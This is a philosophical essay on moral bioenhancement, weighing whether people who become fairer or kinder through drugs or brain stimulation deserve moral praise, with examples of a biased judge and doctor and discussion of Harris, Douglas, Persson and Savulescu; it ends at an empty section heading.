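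Andrew, the doctor, can feel his aversion pulling against his sense of duty, but James, the judge, may have been trying to be fair all along and failing without noticing, because his bias affects how the evidence seems to him. If so, he was already acting from duty when he passed sentences that were too harsh. On the usual view, those sentences had no moral worth because only right acts can have it. After the drug, he acts from the same motive and gets the sentence right. A Kantian who refused him praise would have to explain what was wrong with that motive, since the drug did not change it.

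Arpaly would look at what Andrew now responds to. If he treats a patient because she is in pain, he is acting on what makes it right to treat her. The stimulation may have made this possible, since, as Douglas points out, racial aversion can stop a person from feeling sympathy. Arpaly also thinks that disdain for people makes a person's kindness half-hearted and so less praiseworthy, which suggests that Andrew might deserve more praise once his disdain is gone.

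How much praise Andrew deserves depends on how much he cares about his patients. Even a weak concern for them might be enough to get a doctor through an ordinary morning once nothing opposes it. Arpaly describes people who are kind as long as they have no serious troubles of their own. She thinks they deserve some praise, but less than people whose kindness survives grief or depression. Andrew's kindness could be similarly fragile. We would learn more about his concern for non-white patients from how he acts at the end of a tiring night shift than from how he acts in the first week after his treatment.

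Andrew no longer has Schmuck's struggle. If he deserves less praise as a result, it is because he makes less effort, not because of his motive. Isserow notes that compassionate people struggle too, for instance when they would rather spend the money on themselves.

### Adding a feeling

In Douglas's example, the man who sets his television to flash images of poverty already believes that he ought to do more for the global poor. He is trying to acquire a feeling he lacks. Suppose the images work, his sympathy grows, and he sends money.

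On Kant's strict view, the donor deserves no credit if sympathy moved him to give. Kantians who require duty only as a background check on what he does can give him credit, because he believes he ought to give and, we may suppose, would not let his sympathy lead him into anything he thought wrong. Arpaly can praise him without mentioning duty, provided he sends the money because people are hungry, and Isserow can praise him on the same ground.

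The proviso matters because a drug could produce a warm feeling that had little to do with anyone's needs, and giving under its influence would be like the reflex that Arpaly contrasts with Huck's response to Jim. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply to Harris that he imagines waves of sympathy welling up whether or not there is any reason for them. They use "enhancing sympathy" to mean making someone capable of feeling more of it in response to reasons. Sympathy is always for someone, because of something happening to her, so a drug that clouded a person's view of other people's suffering could not enhance his sympathy. They conclude that effective enhancement presupposes moral reasoning. They also accept that sympathy by itself goes astray, because it favours suffering close at hand, and that a person needs sound judgement as well.

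This answers the charge that enhancement must bypass reasons, but it does so partly by definition. Persson and Savulescu have said what would count as enhancing sympathy, but whether any drug does this is a separate question. MDMA made people worse at recognising fear, and psilocybin mainly increased feeling for people who were happy, so neither effect looks much like greater responsiveness to need.

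An added feeling might also be shallow. Joseph Goebbels complained in his diaries of attacks of "weakness", by which he meant compassion for the regime's victims, and he usually overcame them easily. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reasons as Huck, he deserves almost no praise, because the act owes more to his fatigue than to any real concern. Someone who gives generously for one evening on a drug, and is puzzled by it the next morning, may be in a similar position. But Arpaly does not require a concern to be long-standing. She describes a teacher who has never cared about his pupils until he reads a novel about a school and becomes devoted to them. He deserves as much credit as a colleague who has been devoted for decades. If a drug changed someone that deeply, his motive would pass her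 test, whatever one thinks of its origin.

### Making violence unpleasant

Project Syndicate's *A Clockwork Chemistry* describes Alex, from Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange*, as an unrepentant psychopath whose captors pry his eyes open and make him watch violent images until violence and sex nauseate him. Afterwards he leaves people alone to avoid the nausea, a reason that has nothing to do with them.

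On every one of these theories, Alex deserves no praise for holding back. He isn't moved by the wrongness of hurting people, and his victims' pain means no more to him than it did before. If he holds back to avoid feeling sick, he is like the shopkeeper who is honest for profit. If the nausea overwhelms him, he may not be acting for a reason at all. Harris's comparison with the threat of punishment fits Alex but not Andrew, who still has only his conscience and perhaps the medical authorities to fear if he treats his patients badly.

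The drugs that doctors give to some sex offenders reduce a desire, whereas Alex's conditioning leaves his desires unchanged and attaches a penalty to acting on them. An offender who was already horrified by what he had done but kept giving in to his desires would be closer to Andrew, while one who felt no horror would merely have lost interest in offending.

The citalopram case is harder to classify because the shock experiment did not show why participants acted as they did. If they wanted to spare themselves an unpleasant feeling, they had something in common with Alex, even though their conduct was gentler and nobody had forced them to take the drug.

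Someone might also choose an aversion for good reasons. Douglas's philanderer has told his friends that he has given up going to a certain bar. When he walks past it, fear of embarrassment may be all that keeps him out, and on any of these theories, staying out for that reason deserves little praise in itself. His decision to tell his friends does deserve praise, because he made it to avoid hurting his partner. Arpaly similarly thinks that a serious effort to become a better person is praiseworthy in its own right. So a person can deserve praise for arranging to behave well even where he deserves none for the behaviour that follows. The philanderer takes no drug, which also suggests that the problem with Alex's good behaviour is his motive and not the technology.

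### Could a drug supply the motive of duty?

Harris seems to think that feelings are irrelevant. Persson and Savulescu quote him as saying that more sympathy would be "ethically otiose", and that someone who feels nothing for the global poor needs only to know what is right and that he ought to do it. Harris says people who know this and still do nothing need something like "stiffening the sinews". Persson and Savulescu reply that this is a metaphor for motivation. They say such a person is too weakly motivated to do what he believes he should, and that strengthening his sympathy would make him more likely to do it.

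Proponents of moral enhancement are right that knowledge alone often fails to move people. But a Kantian would object to strengthening sympathy as the remedy. If a man gives because his sympathy is now strong enough, he has become more like the sympathetic helper, whose kindness Kant thought had no moral worth. He lacked enough concern to do right because it is right, and more sympathy does not obviously supply that concern.

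Whether a drug could supply the motive of duty depends on what that motive is. Isserow treats it as a desire to do what is morally right, whatever that turns out to be. If so, a drug could presumably strengthen it in principle, as drugs strengthen or weaken other desires. The experiments so far have measured things like empathy, bias and aversion to harm, which don't indicate how much someone wants to do what is right as such.

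Herman and other Kantians instead regard a desire as an incentive, which can attract a person towards an act but becomes her motive only if she takes it as her reason for acting. A drug might then strengthen or weaken her incentives, but it could not choose for her. This limits what a drug can achieve, because a man who doesn't care about doing right will not begin to care just because he feels warmer towards people. But if the drug altered only James's incentives, he still has to choose the grounds on which to sentence, and he can choose duty just as his unmedicated colleague can.

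Someone who gives sympathy no direct role in morality can still accept that modulating a person's emotions might help them reason. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* points out that some emotions cloud moral judgement, and takes Douglas's examples of racial aversion and aggression as cases where modulation might help. The person must already have the motive of duty, but many people probably do.

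### Does a person need to deliberate at the time?

Danaher contrasts deliberative moral conformity with what he calls brute conformity, in which someone's conduct matches the moral reasons although she has not reflected on them. His example, a gunman's victim, makes brute conformity look worthless. But a woman who jumps into a river as soon as she sees a child fall in has not reflected on the moral reasons either. Most people would admire her more for that than if she had first stood on the bank and worked out what she owed the child.

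One argument in favour of enhanced conduct starts from moral exemplars, who often help without stopping to think. Their spontaneity seems to add to the worth of what they do. Williams thought that some human gestures typically bypass the conscience and come straight from concern for another person. If acting without deliberation can make an act better, then an enhanced person's act is not worse simply because they did not deliberate.

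A Kantian can reply that the exemplar may have worked out long ago what she owes to people in danger, even if we don't see her deliberate. Williams's husband may likewise have settled the question already. Isserow cites Ron Aboodi's observation that many people find it obvious that the man should save his wife, so a husband who pauses to wonder about it looks morally naive. On this account, we admire prompt action because it shows that the person already knows what to do. This is a fair point about many exemplars, but it doesn't count against Andrew, who has known for years that he ought to treat all his patients alike. It also doesn't fit Huck, who had thought about the matter and reached the wrong conclusion.

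A better objection is that spontaneity alone does not make an act praiseworthy. Arpaly discusses Aristotle's view of a man who defends his city without hesitation because he is drunk, or because he is pathologically unable to feel fear. He may act as promptly as a brave man and from an equally pure motive, but he does not deserve the same praise, because he has not shown that he cares about doing right more than he fears death. Promptness is a sign of deep concern when the person had something to overcome. A drug that removed fear or hesitation would make its user quicker to act, but her quickness would be weaker evidence of how much she cared. The river rescue therefore can't show that enhanced conduct deserves full praise, though it does show that Harris would be wrong to demand reasoning before every praiseworthy act.

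His case is stronger for acts that need thought. Someone whose sympathy makes her recoil from hurting an attacker has to be able to notice that the feeling is a poor guide and overrule it. In Isserow's milder example, a conference organiser is inclined to invite a friend to speak, then asks herself whether it would be fairer to invite a stranger whose work suits the topic better. Sentencing also needs thought, and nobody would admire a judge for doing it as quickly as a rescuer jumps into a river. James has to compare the defendant's record with other people's, listen to both sides and ask whether his first impression is fair. The drug may improve that impression, but he still has to do this thinking himself.

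## Is the enhanced person responsible for the good act?

Suppose James does this thinking and passes a fair sentence because he cares about fairness. A critic could still doubt that he deserves credit for the sentence, since he would not have passed it without a pill.

*Enhancement and desert* (Douglas 2018) uses "responsible" in the sense of attributability: a person is responsible for an act if it is a product or expression of his agency. Causing something is not enough, because a man who faints and knocks over a vase causes the damage without doing anything. A person can also be responsible for an act without deserving praise for it. Buying milk is fully attributable to the shopper, but nobody admires him for it. Attributability is probably necessary for praise, though, so if the drug made James less responsible for his sentences, he could claim less credit for them.

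### Freedom to fall

The phrase "free to fall" comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made humans able to stand firm but free to fall. Harris thinks that evolution did most of what Milton credits to God, but he keeps the idea that we are free to fall. A person can know what is good and fail to do it, and Harris calls the space between knowing and doing "a region entirely inhabited by freedom". He writes that "there is no virtue in doing what you must", since without that space doing good would no longer be a choice.

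Whether this applies to James depends on what the drug prevents. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that Harris sometimes means the freedom to do wrong and sometimes the freedom to choose to do wrong. In *A Clockwork Orange*, for example, the prison chaplain complains that Alex has lost the power to choose. Pugh disagrees, because Alex can still choose to attack someone, though nausea then stops him. To take away the choice itself, his captors would have had to change his feelings so that he never decided on violence.

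James's drug has neither effect. It makes one kind of wrongdoing less tempting, but he can still choose it and carry it out. He might hand down a savage sentence because he is in a bad mood or wants to look tough before an election.

Douglas draws a similar line. If an intervention gave him a powerful desire to donate to charity, he might lose some of his freedom to be immoral, because the new desire could act as a brute constraint on his true self. But if it weakened biases that distort his moral reasoning, or temptations to act against his own judgement, it would remove a constraint. He would be freer to do right, and it is difficult to see how he would be less free to do wrong. In his 2008 article, he also observed that anyone who thinks Smith loses freedom by losing bad motives must count inner psychological constraints, as well as external ones, as limits on freedom, but racial aversion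 would then be such a limit too.

Plenty of people would never torture a cat, and nobody thinks them unfree. This counts against the objection that a man with no temptation left is unfree because he is bound to do right, and so "must" do it in Harris's sense. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, a reply to Harris, makes the point more generally with a dilemma. If people can act freely even when earlier causes settle whether they will do what they think good, then a judicious enhancement takes away no freedom, and people simply do what they think good more often. If people are free only because earlier causes leave the matter open, then no enhancement can be fully effective, since that freedom limits what it can do. The first half of this argument is too quick. A hypnotist's command might also settle what someone does, and most people who think that freedom is compatible with being caused to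 act would still want to deny that the hypnotized person acts freely, so a lot depends on which enhancements count as "judicious".

No intervention in the experiments came close to leaving people no choice. Volunteers on citalopram still accepted money in exchange for the stranger's pain, though they demanded more. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* similarly argues that magnetic and electrical stimulation is more likely to shift a person's tendencies in some moral decisions than to make wrongdoing impossible.

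Harris's critics also reply that the freedom to do wrong may be worth giving up. Douglas notes that if we see one person about to murder another, we should step in, even though this restricts the would-be murderer's freedom. DeGrazia (2013) argues similarly in *Moral enhancement, freedom, and what we (should) value in moral behaviour*. In a passage that Specker and colleagues quote, he warns that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom", because moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is. This is a good answer to someone who wants to forbid enhancement, but it doesn't show that the enhanced person deserves praise. A man whom bystanders hold back deserves no credit for the murder he didn't commit, so if James deserves praise, it is because he remains free.

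### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu think people can deserve praise even when they could not have done wrong. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act without having been able to do otherwise. Suppose you weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. If you had been about to decide wrongly, a mechanism in your brain would have forced the right decision on you, but it stayed idle. You could not have decided wrongly, yet you decided for the same reasons as someone with a normal brain, and it is hard to see why that person should deserve praise and you should not.

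Persson and Savulescu's God Machine is an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to murder, rape or torture, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It doesn't prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse.

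Suppose two nephews stand to inherit from a rich aunt, and both have a moral enhancement that removes any intention to kill. One is tempted to poison her but decides against it because she has a right to live. The other decides to poison her, and the enhancement then removes his intention. Neither could have killed her, but only the first deserves any credit for her survival.

The second nephew, however, will believe that he changed his own mind, and so will anyone he tells. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* raises a related complaint, that people living under the machine seem unable to give themselves or others warranted praise for abstaining from grave wrongs. Losing the knowledge of who deserves praise would be a real loss, but the first nephew would still deserve praise.

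Harris compares the person with the mechanism in her brain to a man in a room that he doesn't know is locked, who is certainly not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but they think he can still stay freely. If he stays because he has promised to sit with a sick friend, the lock plays no part in his decision. They also consider a man who could try the door but doesn't bother, because he wants to stay in any case. It would be peculiar if whether he stayed freely depended on whether the door was locked, when he had freely chosen not to find out.

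Harris also argues that Persson and Savulescu's view would refute the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what he cannot do. It would not, because the man in the locked room can do what he ought to do, which is to stay. They reject only the separate idea that people are responsible just when they could have acted otherwise. They point out that Harris's argument also assumes that moral duties are incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes settle everything. This is awkward for him, since he has said that some version of compatibilism is probably right.

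When Persson and Savulescu took Harris to mean that people who are not free to fall deserve no praise, he replied, "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty." This seems to conflict with his earlier remark about virtue. Pugh tries to reconcile the two by reading Harris as an Aristotelian. On this reading, a flourishing human life consists of virtuous activity, and activity requires decisions that make a difference to the world. Under the God Machine, the aunt survives whatever her nephews decide, so neither is responsible for her survival. Pugh doubts that responsibility requires making such a difference. Even people who think it requires real alternatives could say that the first nephew has the relevant one, since it is up to him whether he spares his aunt himself or the machine does it for him.

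Zohny (2018), in *Moral enhancement and the good life*, suggests that Harris's underlying worry is about the well-being of people who lose the freedom to fall. If so, this might be a serious reason not to build a God Machine, but it has no bearing on what anyone deserves. The same is true of Robert Sparrow's objection in *Better living through chemistry*. Sparrow argues that the machine could make people unfree even if it only ever intervened against immoral choices, much as a slave is unfree even if a kindly owner never interferes. He may be right, but an enslaved woman who nurses a sick neighbour deserves no less praise because her owner could have stopped her.

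Even so, the God Machine example does not settle James's case. The first nephew still deserves credit because the machine did nothing, whereas James's drug affects him all day. The drug is part of what leads to every sentence he passes, so a critic can ask whether that conduct is really his.

### Where the motive came from

Danaher distinguishes two conditions that such a critic might impose: the person's reasons must originate in him, or every step in the process leading to the act must be deliberative.

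If originating a motive means being its ultimate source, the first condition is too strict, because nobody could meet it if determinism is true. According to Zohny, DeGrazia makes a similar point about enhancement: we do not create our moral dispositions anyway, so a drug that alters them takes no authorship away from us. On a weaker reading, Andrew, the doctor who had magnetic stimulation to rid himself of his racial aversion, easily meets the condition, because he disapproved of the aversion and decided to have the treatment. Danaher concludes that the argument gives us at most a reason to avoid coerced enhancement, and we had that reason already.

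Andrew does fail the second condition, because at one link in the chain a magnetic pulse did something that his thinking had failed to do. But almost everyone else fails it too. Douglas mentions parents who punish small children for hurting others and reward them for sharing, which doesn't appeal to the children's reason. He notes that Aristotle can be read as saying that virtue consists of emotional dispositions that people acquire by habit early in life and later refine with their intellect. Even Kant, who thought morality was a matter of reason, allowed rewards and punishments a limited role in teaching the discipline that moral reasoning needs. Harris's list of methods of moral improvement that work includes instilling habits of respect for others.

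A woman whose parents raised her to be generous may never have had to argue herself into it. Few people would say she deserves less praise than a man whose parents taught him nothing and who later reasoned his way to generosity. Yet she would deserve less if good conduct earned full praise only when deliberation produced it from start to finish. Even the man must have picked up the habit of taking arguments seriously from somewhere, and presumably nobody argued him into that.

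A critic might make an exception for childhood. Toddlers can't yet reflect on their motives, so discipline doesn't bypass a capacity they have, whereas a drug given to an adult might. This objection is more sensible, and it would apply if someone had given James the drug without his knowledge. But James used his capacity for reflection when he decided to take it. Adults' characters also often change without their being persuaded by an argument. People may become gentler after having a child or losing a parent, and we don't think less of their gentleness for that.

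Harris argues that Douglas's non-medical examples differ from drugs because the philanderer and the man with the television are following deliberate strategies. Pugh replies that anyone who knowingly takes a drug is doing the same, and he adds a case in which the people affected had no strategy. After some studies suggested that a shade called Baker-Miller pink makes people less aggressive, a naval correctional unit painted its holding cells that colour, and violent confrontations reportedly fell. A prisoner who sits quietly because of the colour has not earned praise. But if he uses the calm to apologise to the man he hit yesterday, he seems to deserve credit for the apology.

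### Does the history matter at all?

In 1971, Frankfurt also developed a theory on which only a person's present psychology matters. Someone acts freely when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by. An addict who wishes his craving had no power over him is not responsible when it leads him to take the drug. On this theory, it matters that James's wish to be fair now guides his sentences and that he wants it to, but not how he came to be this way.

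However, a skilled manipulator could give someone both a desire and the endorsement of it. Alfred Mele, among others, argues that a person hypnotised into wanting something does not act freely on that desire, even if she now identifies with it. Pugh adopts Mele's condition that a desire is not authentically a person's own if it arose in a way that bypassed her control over her mental life. Under this condition, desires produced by brainwashing would not be authentic even if the victim had no complaint.

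John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza combine the two approaches. They require an act to come from the person's own "mechanism", the process that led to her decision. That process must also be moderately responsive to reasons, so that she would have decided differently if given good enough reason. The ownership requirement is historical, since they think people make such a process their own by coming to take responsibility for it. DeGrazia also considers history, but he lets the person's own view of it help decide whether a desire is authentically hers. He thinks it is if she identifies with it, and if her doing so is not mainly the result of influences that she would find alienating on careful reflection.

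When James chooses the drug and knows what it does, he passes all these tests. But choosing a drug is not always enough. Zohny imagines a woman called Beneficent who takes a pill to become a better person. At first she is kinder and happier. Then she sells most of her furniture and donates the money, gives a kidney to a stranger, loses touch with her friends and cries herself to sleep over other people's suffering. She hardly chose all this by choosing the pill. DeGrazia's test is also hard to apply to her, because it is unclear which version of her should do the reflecting. She might have been horrified at the prospect before she took the pill, but now she might only regret not starting sooner.

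Suppose that James never chose the drug. A colleague who was tired of his harsh sentences has been slipping it into his coffee. On Frankfurt's theory, this makes no difference to James's responsibility. On Mele's condition, he seems less responsible, because the colleague bypassed his control over his own mind. But the drug only removed an aversion. James formed his wish to be fair over many years, and the drug did not change that history. Fischer and Ravizza's view could support either answer. The process behind his verdicts responds better to reasons now that race distorts it less, but it may no longer be the process for which he took responsibility.

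The verdict changes if the colleague secretly gives a selfish man a passion for feeding the hungry. The man's donations come from a motive he didn't form and never had a chance to assess, so under Mele's condition he would not deserve credit for them. If he finds out what happened, thinks it over and decides to carry on giving, he has a better claim to praise, although the passion will probably influence that decision.

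Some critics, including Michael Hauskeller, object that moral enhancement gives one person control over another's desires. Hauskeller fears that people would stop seeing themselves as free and equal, and would become means to the end of morality. Pugh replies that pink cell walls would then be just as great a threat, which is hard to believe. The objection also has an odd consequence for praise. Suppose James's doctor prescribes propranolol for his blood pressure and, without either of them knowing it, the drug weakens his bias. Nobody is controlling James, so on this view his fair sentences are his own. But if the colleague puts the same tablets in his coffee to make him fairer, the sentences are not his own, even though he thinks, feels and decides exactly as he would have on the prescription. The colleague has certainly wronged James, but that seems to be a reason to blame the colleague,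 not to think less of James's work as a judge.

Openly forcing a drug on someone is also wrong, and again it need not reduce the praise he deserves later. Zohny's example is Pido, a paedophile who receives regular injections against his will. He loses his urges, but he also becomes so depressed that he stops eating and washing. Pido deserves no praise for leaving children alone, because he no longer wants to abuse them and has shown no concern for them. Suppose instead that a court orders James to take his drug or leave the bench, and he takes it grudgingly. The threat explains why he takes the drug, but not why he stays late to reread a defendant's file. The man who gave his money to charity at gunpoint deserved no credit because the threat made him perform the good act itself.

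### Credit for taking the drug

Like the philanderer's decision to tell his friends about the bar, James's decision to take the drug can deserve praise in its own right. He has to admit to himself that he is biased, which many judges would rather not do, and accept any risks from the drug for the sake of defendants he may never see again. If he takes it only because a newspaper is about to publish his sentencing record, he deserves little praise for taking it. He can still deserve praise for the sentence if he cares about the defendant once the trial begins.

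It is less clear whether the praise James deserves for taking the drug extends to what he does afterwards. Philosophers often trace blame for an act back to an earlier choice. A driver who is too drunk to steer is to blame for a crash because he chose to get drunk. By the same logic, James might deserve credit for each fair sentence because he chose the drug that made it possible.

But if all the credit comes from one decision, the credit should not grow with the number of cases. Otherwise, a judge who hears many cases would earn more praise than an equally well-meaning judge who hears few, just because his district has more arrests. Tracing also seems to work only for results the person could have foreseen. Beneficent could foresee that her pill would make her more patient and generous, but not that she would give away a kidney.

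If James has good reasons of his own for how he acts in court, the praise he deserves doesn't need to come from his decision to take the drug. He may also have to earn praise for that decision more than once. If the drug wears off overnight, he has to decide every morning whether to take it, and some mornings he may not feel like being fair.

### The player and his pharmacist

The political philosopher Michael Sandel raises a different worry, about sport, in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007). He thinks hitting seventy home runs with the help of steroids is less of an achievement than hitting them through training and effort. The more the drugs contribute, he says, the more our admiration "shifts from the player to his pharmacist". Daniel Tobey, whom Douglas quotes, compares enhancement to ordering in a meal instead of cooking it. The food may taste better, but we can't take credit for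 it. If Sandel and Tobey are right, some of the credit for James's fair sentences belongs to whoever designed the drug.

Douglas grants some appeal to the idea that people are less responsible for an achievement when others are partly responsible for it. Suppose a yachtswoman wins a regatta because a friend lent her an especially fast boat, or a Formula One driver wins a grand prix because his team built the fastest car. The rules may entitle them to their trophies, but they seem less worthy of them than they would have been with ordinary equipment.

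That inference works only if each achievement comes with a fixed amount of responsibility. Douglas tests this assumption by comparing three people who rob a corner store together with a fourth who robs another store alone. If the amount were fixed, each of the three would bear about a third of the lone robber's responsibility and should get about a third of the punishment. Hardly anyone thinks so. The total amount of responsibility can therefore grow as more people take part.

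Douglas's example is about blame, but praise seems to work the same way. If three passers-by lift a car off a child, her parents don't owe each of them a third of the thanks they would have owed a single rescuer. Prize money has to be divided among joint winners because it is a fixed sum, but praise doesn't seem to be. A chemist who spent years developing James's drug because she hated injustice in the courts may deserve a great deal of admiration without James deserving any less.

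Sandel could also say that James has outsourced part of the job. The driver with the faster car can get the same result with less training and worse tactics, so the win owes less to his agency. Douglas's first reply, which he calls a quick response, is that some enhancements increase a person's agency. False beliefs and unwanted impulses interfere with people's decisions, so removing them makes a person's decisions more his own. Douglas doesn't rely on this reply, partly because it covers only a narrow range of enhancements. He also foresees the objection that what matters is how much of her potential agency a person uses, and a drug may only raise the potential. But James's drug falls within that range, since his aversion used to interfere with his judgement and the chemist did none of the judging for him.

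Douglas's main reply covers more cases. He argues that if outsourcing makes people less responsible, it must be because they rely less on their own agency, and it shouldn't matter whether another person or luck made this possible. For example, a scientist who happens to find herself in an inspiring place with no distractions makes discoveries with less exertion than a rival in a noisy building, but we don't normally regard her discoveries as any less her own.

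Douglas offers two explanations. Perhaps a person is fully responsible as long as she contributes enough of her own agency, and contributing more makes no difference. Or perhaps she needs only executive control, which means deciding how to use her abilities, other people's help and any other resources she has. On the second explanation, the driver would be fully responsible for his win if he had actively helped choose the new technology for his car. Douglas concludes that most enhancements leave people fully responsible for what they achieve.

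Executive control is the more convincing explanation. The yachtswoman surely put a lot of her own agency into the race, so a threshold of agency would have to be very high to explain why she seems less responsible for winning. The sporting example is also misleading because a race is meant to compare the competitors, and a faster boat makes that comparison unfair. A trial isn't meant to compare judges or to find out whether James could have been fair with less help.

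James has the relevant kind of executive control because he decides whether to take the drug and then decides each case. The chemist knows nothing about the defendants. Douglas accepts, however, that an enhancement can reduce what a person deserves if it drastically reduces the role of his own agency. If the drug's makers also used an earpiece to tell James what sentence to give each defendant, he would be announcing their decisions, however fair those were.

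## Is the good conduct too much a matter of luck?

Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because, in his market, they happen to be the most profitable. If his customers couldn't count their change and had nowhere else to shop, an unfair price might be more profitable, and he would charge that instead. According to Danaher's *Douglas on Moral Enhancement and Superficiality (Part Three)*, the problem with the shopkeeper is that he does the right thing by accident.

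Philosophers broadly agree that an act has no moral worth if it is right merely by accident, though they disagree about what counts as an accident. Harris says that nobody can do science by accident, and he seems to think that changing people's emotions could lead to good conduct only by accident. Douglas mentions one possible reason for this view in his 2015 survey. Reading, discussion and reflection often work by improving a person's understanding of morality, which she can then apply to new situations. Someone who takes a drug may behave better in familiar situations without understanding morality any better.

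Danaher sets out the unreliability argument roughly like this:

1. A right act deserves moral praise only if it comes from a psychological process that reliably leads to right acts, in other possible circumstances as well as the actual ones.
2. Direct emotional modulation does not give people such a process, at least by comparison with deliberation.
3. So the right acts it produces do not deserve moral praise.

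Harris again needs only the weaker conclusion that such acts deserve less praise. To support the second step, Danaher imagines a drug that reduces violent impulses in every situation. This would usually help, but violence is sometimes morally necessary, and the drug would then make it harder to act rightly.

### A drug that calms too much

Suppose a man with a violent temper meets 100 situations in which he might use force. In 90 of them he ought to restrain himself, and in the other 10 he ought to use force, for example to drag an attacker off a victim. Before treatment, he acts rightly in 60 of the 90 and 8 of the 10, which makes 68 in all. After taking a calming drug, he acts rightly in 88 of the 90 but only 1 of the 10, which makes 89 in all.

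His moral conformity has gone up a lot. He wrongly uses force in 28 fewer cases but fails to intervene in 7 more. Whether that is better overall depends on how serious the cases are, since leaving one person to a murderer could be worse than many shoves in a bar.

But he has almost stopped responding to whether a situation calls for force. Before the drug, he used force in 80% of the situations that called for it and 33% of those that didn't, a gap of 47 percentage points. On the drug, the figures are 10% and 2%, a gap of 8 points. A man too timid ever to use force would get 90 right, one more than the man on the drug, but nobody would think this made him a good judge of when to fight.

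The improvement also depends on where he lives. If force were right in 50 of the 100 situations and he behaved at the same rates, taking the drug would lower his score from about 73 to about 54. The drug raises his score only if force is right in fewer than about 31 of every 100 situations. In a peaceful town, he does well on the drug for much the same reason that the shopkeeper does well in an honest market.

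James's drug, by contrast, could increase his sensitivity to reasons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he sentences 100 African-American defendants, of whom 30 deserve a severe sentence and 70 a light one. Without the drug, he is severe with 29 of the 30 and 30 of the 70, so he gets 69 sentences right. With it, he is severe with 28 of the 30 and 7 of the 70, so he gets 91 right. His conformity rises about as much as the violent man's did, but the gap between his rates of severity toward the two groups grows from 54 percentage points to 83. So the second step of the argument is true of some drugs and false of others, and a person's overall score doesn't show which kind he has taken.

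### The right amount of an emotion

Harris would expect most emotions to be like the violent man's anger. He writes that the traits that seem to lead to wickedness are also needed for "any sort of moral life at all". Douglas doubts that this is true of xenophobia, which does not seem to help anyone act morally in normal circumstances, but he accepts Harris's claim for many other emotions. People who love their families too much may treat everyone else unfairly, but people with no such love would hardly be better. Strong envy often makes people behave badly, but a little can lead them to do something worthwhile. Sympathy for victims can bias a judge in a criminal trial, but it is useful to someone who can help victims through charity.

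Moral enhancement therefore requires what Douglas calls fine-tuning, and the right dose may depend on how strong the troublesome emotion was to begin with. He concedes that success with imprecise methods might take a lot of luck, but answers that medicine has the same problem. Almost any treatment is harmful in excess, and doctors respond by being careful and making treatments more precise.

That is a reasonable answer to the question of whether anyone should try such a drug. The question about praise is different, because luck can affect both what the drug does to a person and whether he then acts rightly. James might be lucky that the drug, at the dose he takes, removes his bias and leaves his other feelings alone, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky each time he passes a fair sentence. A surgeon may have been very lucky to survive a childhood illness, but when she operates well thirty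 years later, she does so by skill. The violent man's luck does more to weaken the case for praise, because even after the drug has taken effect, he acts rightly only when the situation happens to suit his new temperament.

Cruder interventions could make a person's conduct depend almost entirely on luck. In experiments he described in a 1969 book, the Yale physiologist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by electrically stimulating its brain. He also used brain stimulation to make a woman suddenly furious while she was calmly playing the guitar. Delgado hoped that such methods would eventually produce a "less cruel, happier, and better man". But the woman had no reason to be furious, and if he had made her feel kind instead, her kindness would have had just as little to do with the people around her.

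### Can unreliable conduct become reliable?

Danaher summarises several of Douglas's replies to the unreliability argument. One draws on Aristotle's view that people learn what is good partly by doing it. If the violent man goes a year without hitting anyone, he may notice that his children have stopped flinching, and he may begin to understand what he used to do to them. He might then behave well in situations where the drug alone would not have helped him.

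Danaher points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that the conduct is unreliable at first. The man may also learn the wrong lesson, because he gets plenty of practice at restraint and almost none at using force when he should. He could learn from the nine occasions when he failed to step in, but only if he recognised them as failures. If everyone congratulates him on how calm he has become, he may decide that force is never right.

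Another reply is that an emotion can prevent people from acquiring moral knowledge. In Danaher's example, anger and self-love stop someone from seeing the value of charity, and once a drug has weakened these emotions, he may see it almost immediately. This reply works better than the appeal to practice, and it works best for someone like James, who already knows how he should treat defendants and so can be reliable from his first day on the drug. But someone might lose his anger and self-love and still see no point in charity.

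Douglas replies that deliberation comes with no guarantee either. Many people have read *The Life You Can Save*, Peter Singer's book about what the rich owe to the poor, without becoming more generous. Danaher calls this a draw. That seems too quick, because the second step of the argument is a comparison, and one medicine can work far more often than another even if both sometimes fail. Deliberation also has an advantage over a calmer temper, because someone who has reasoned badly can review his reasoning and find the mistake.

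On the other hand, reasoning can lead a person to do something his feelings would have prevented. Douglas mentions Heinrich Himmler, who believed that morality required the extermination of the Jews, and therefore that he and others ought to suppress any sympathy for them. If Himmler had been less able to control his sympathy, he would have behaved better. So it is hard to say in general which method is more reliable. Douglas's replies show that enhanced conduct can become reliable, and may be reliable at once for someone who already understands what he ought to do. But they give little reason to think that the violent man's conduct is reliable now.

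A critic might doubt that even James is such an easy case. Carman (2021), in *The limits of direct modulation of emotion for moral enhancement*, objects that an emotion is part of a network that includes a person's other dispositions, what she cares about and wants, and beliefs that affect how she sees a situation. If a drug weakens only the emotion, the rest of the network will go on producing bad motives. James might lose his aversion but still want the approval of the people he grew up with, or assume that defendants from a certain neighbourhood are lying. He would then be fair only in cases where that desire or assumption made no difference. Kudlek, in *The Role of Emotion Modulation in Moral Bioenhancement Debate*, also doubts that changing particular emotions would have the results that advocates expect.

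Carman concludes that direct modulation is likely to be ineffective. That may be right for many people, but a person's other attitudes can also help. James cares about justice and is ashamed of his bias, and he keeps those attitudes when he takes the drug. Someone who improves by deliberating has a similar problem. If an argument convinces a man that immigrants haven't taken his job, he may keep the resentment that made him want to believe it, and find another reason to dislike them.

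### Improving the reasoning instead

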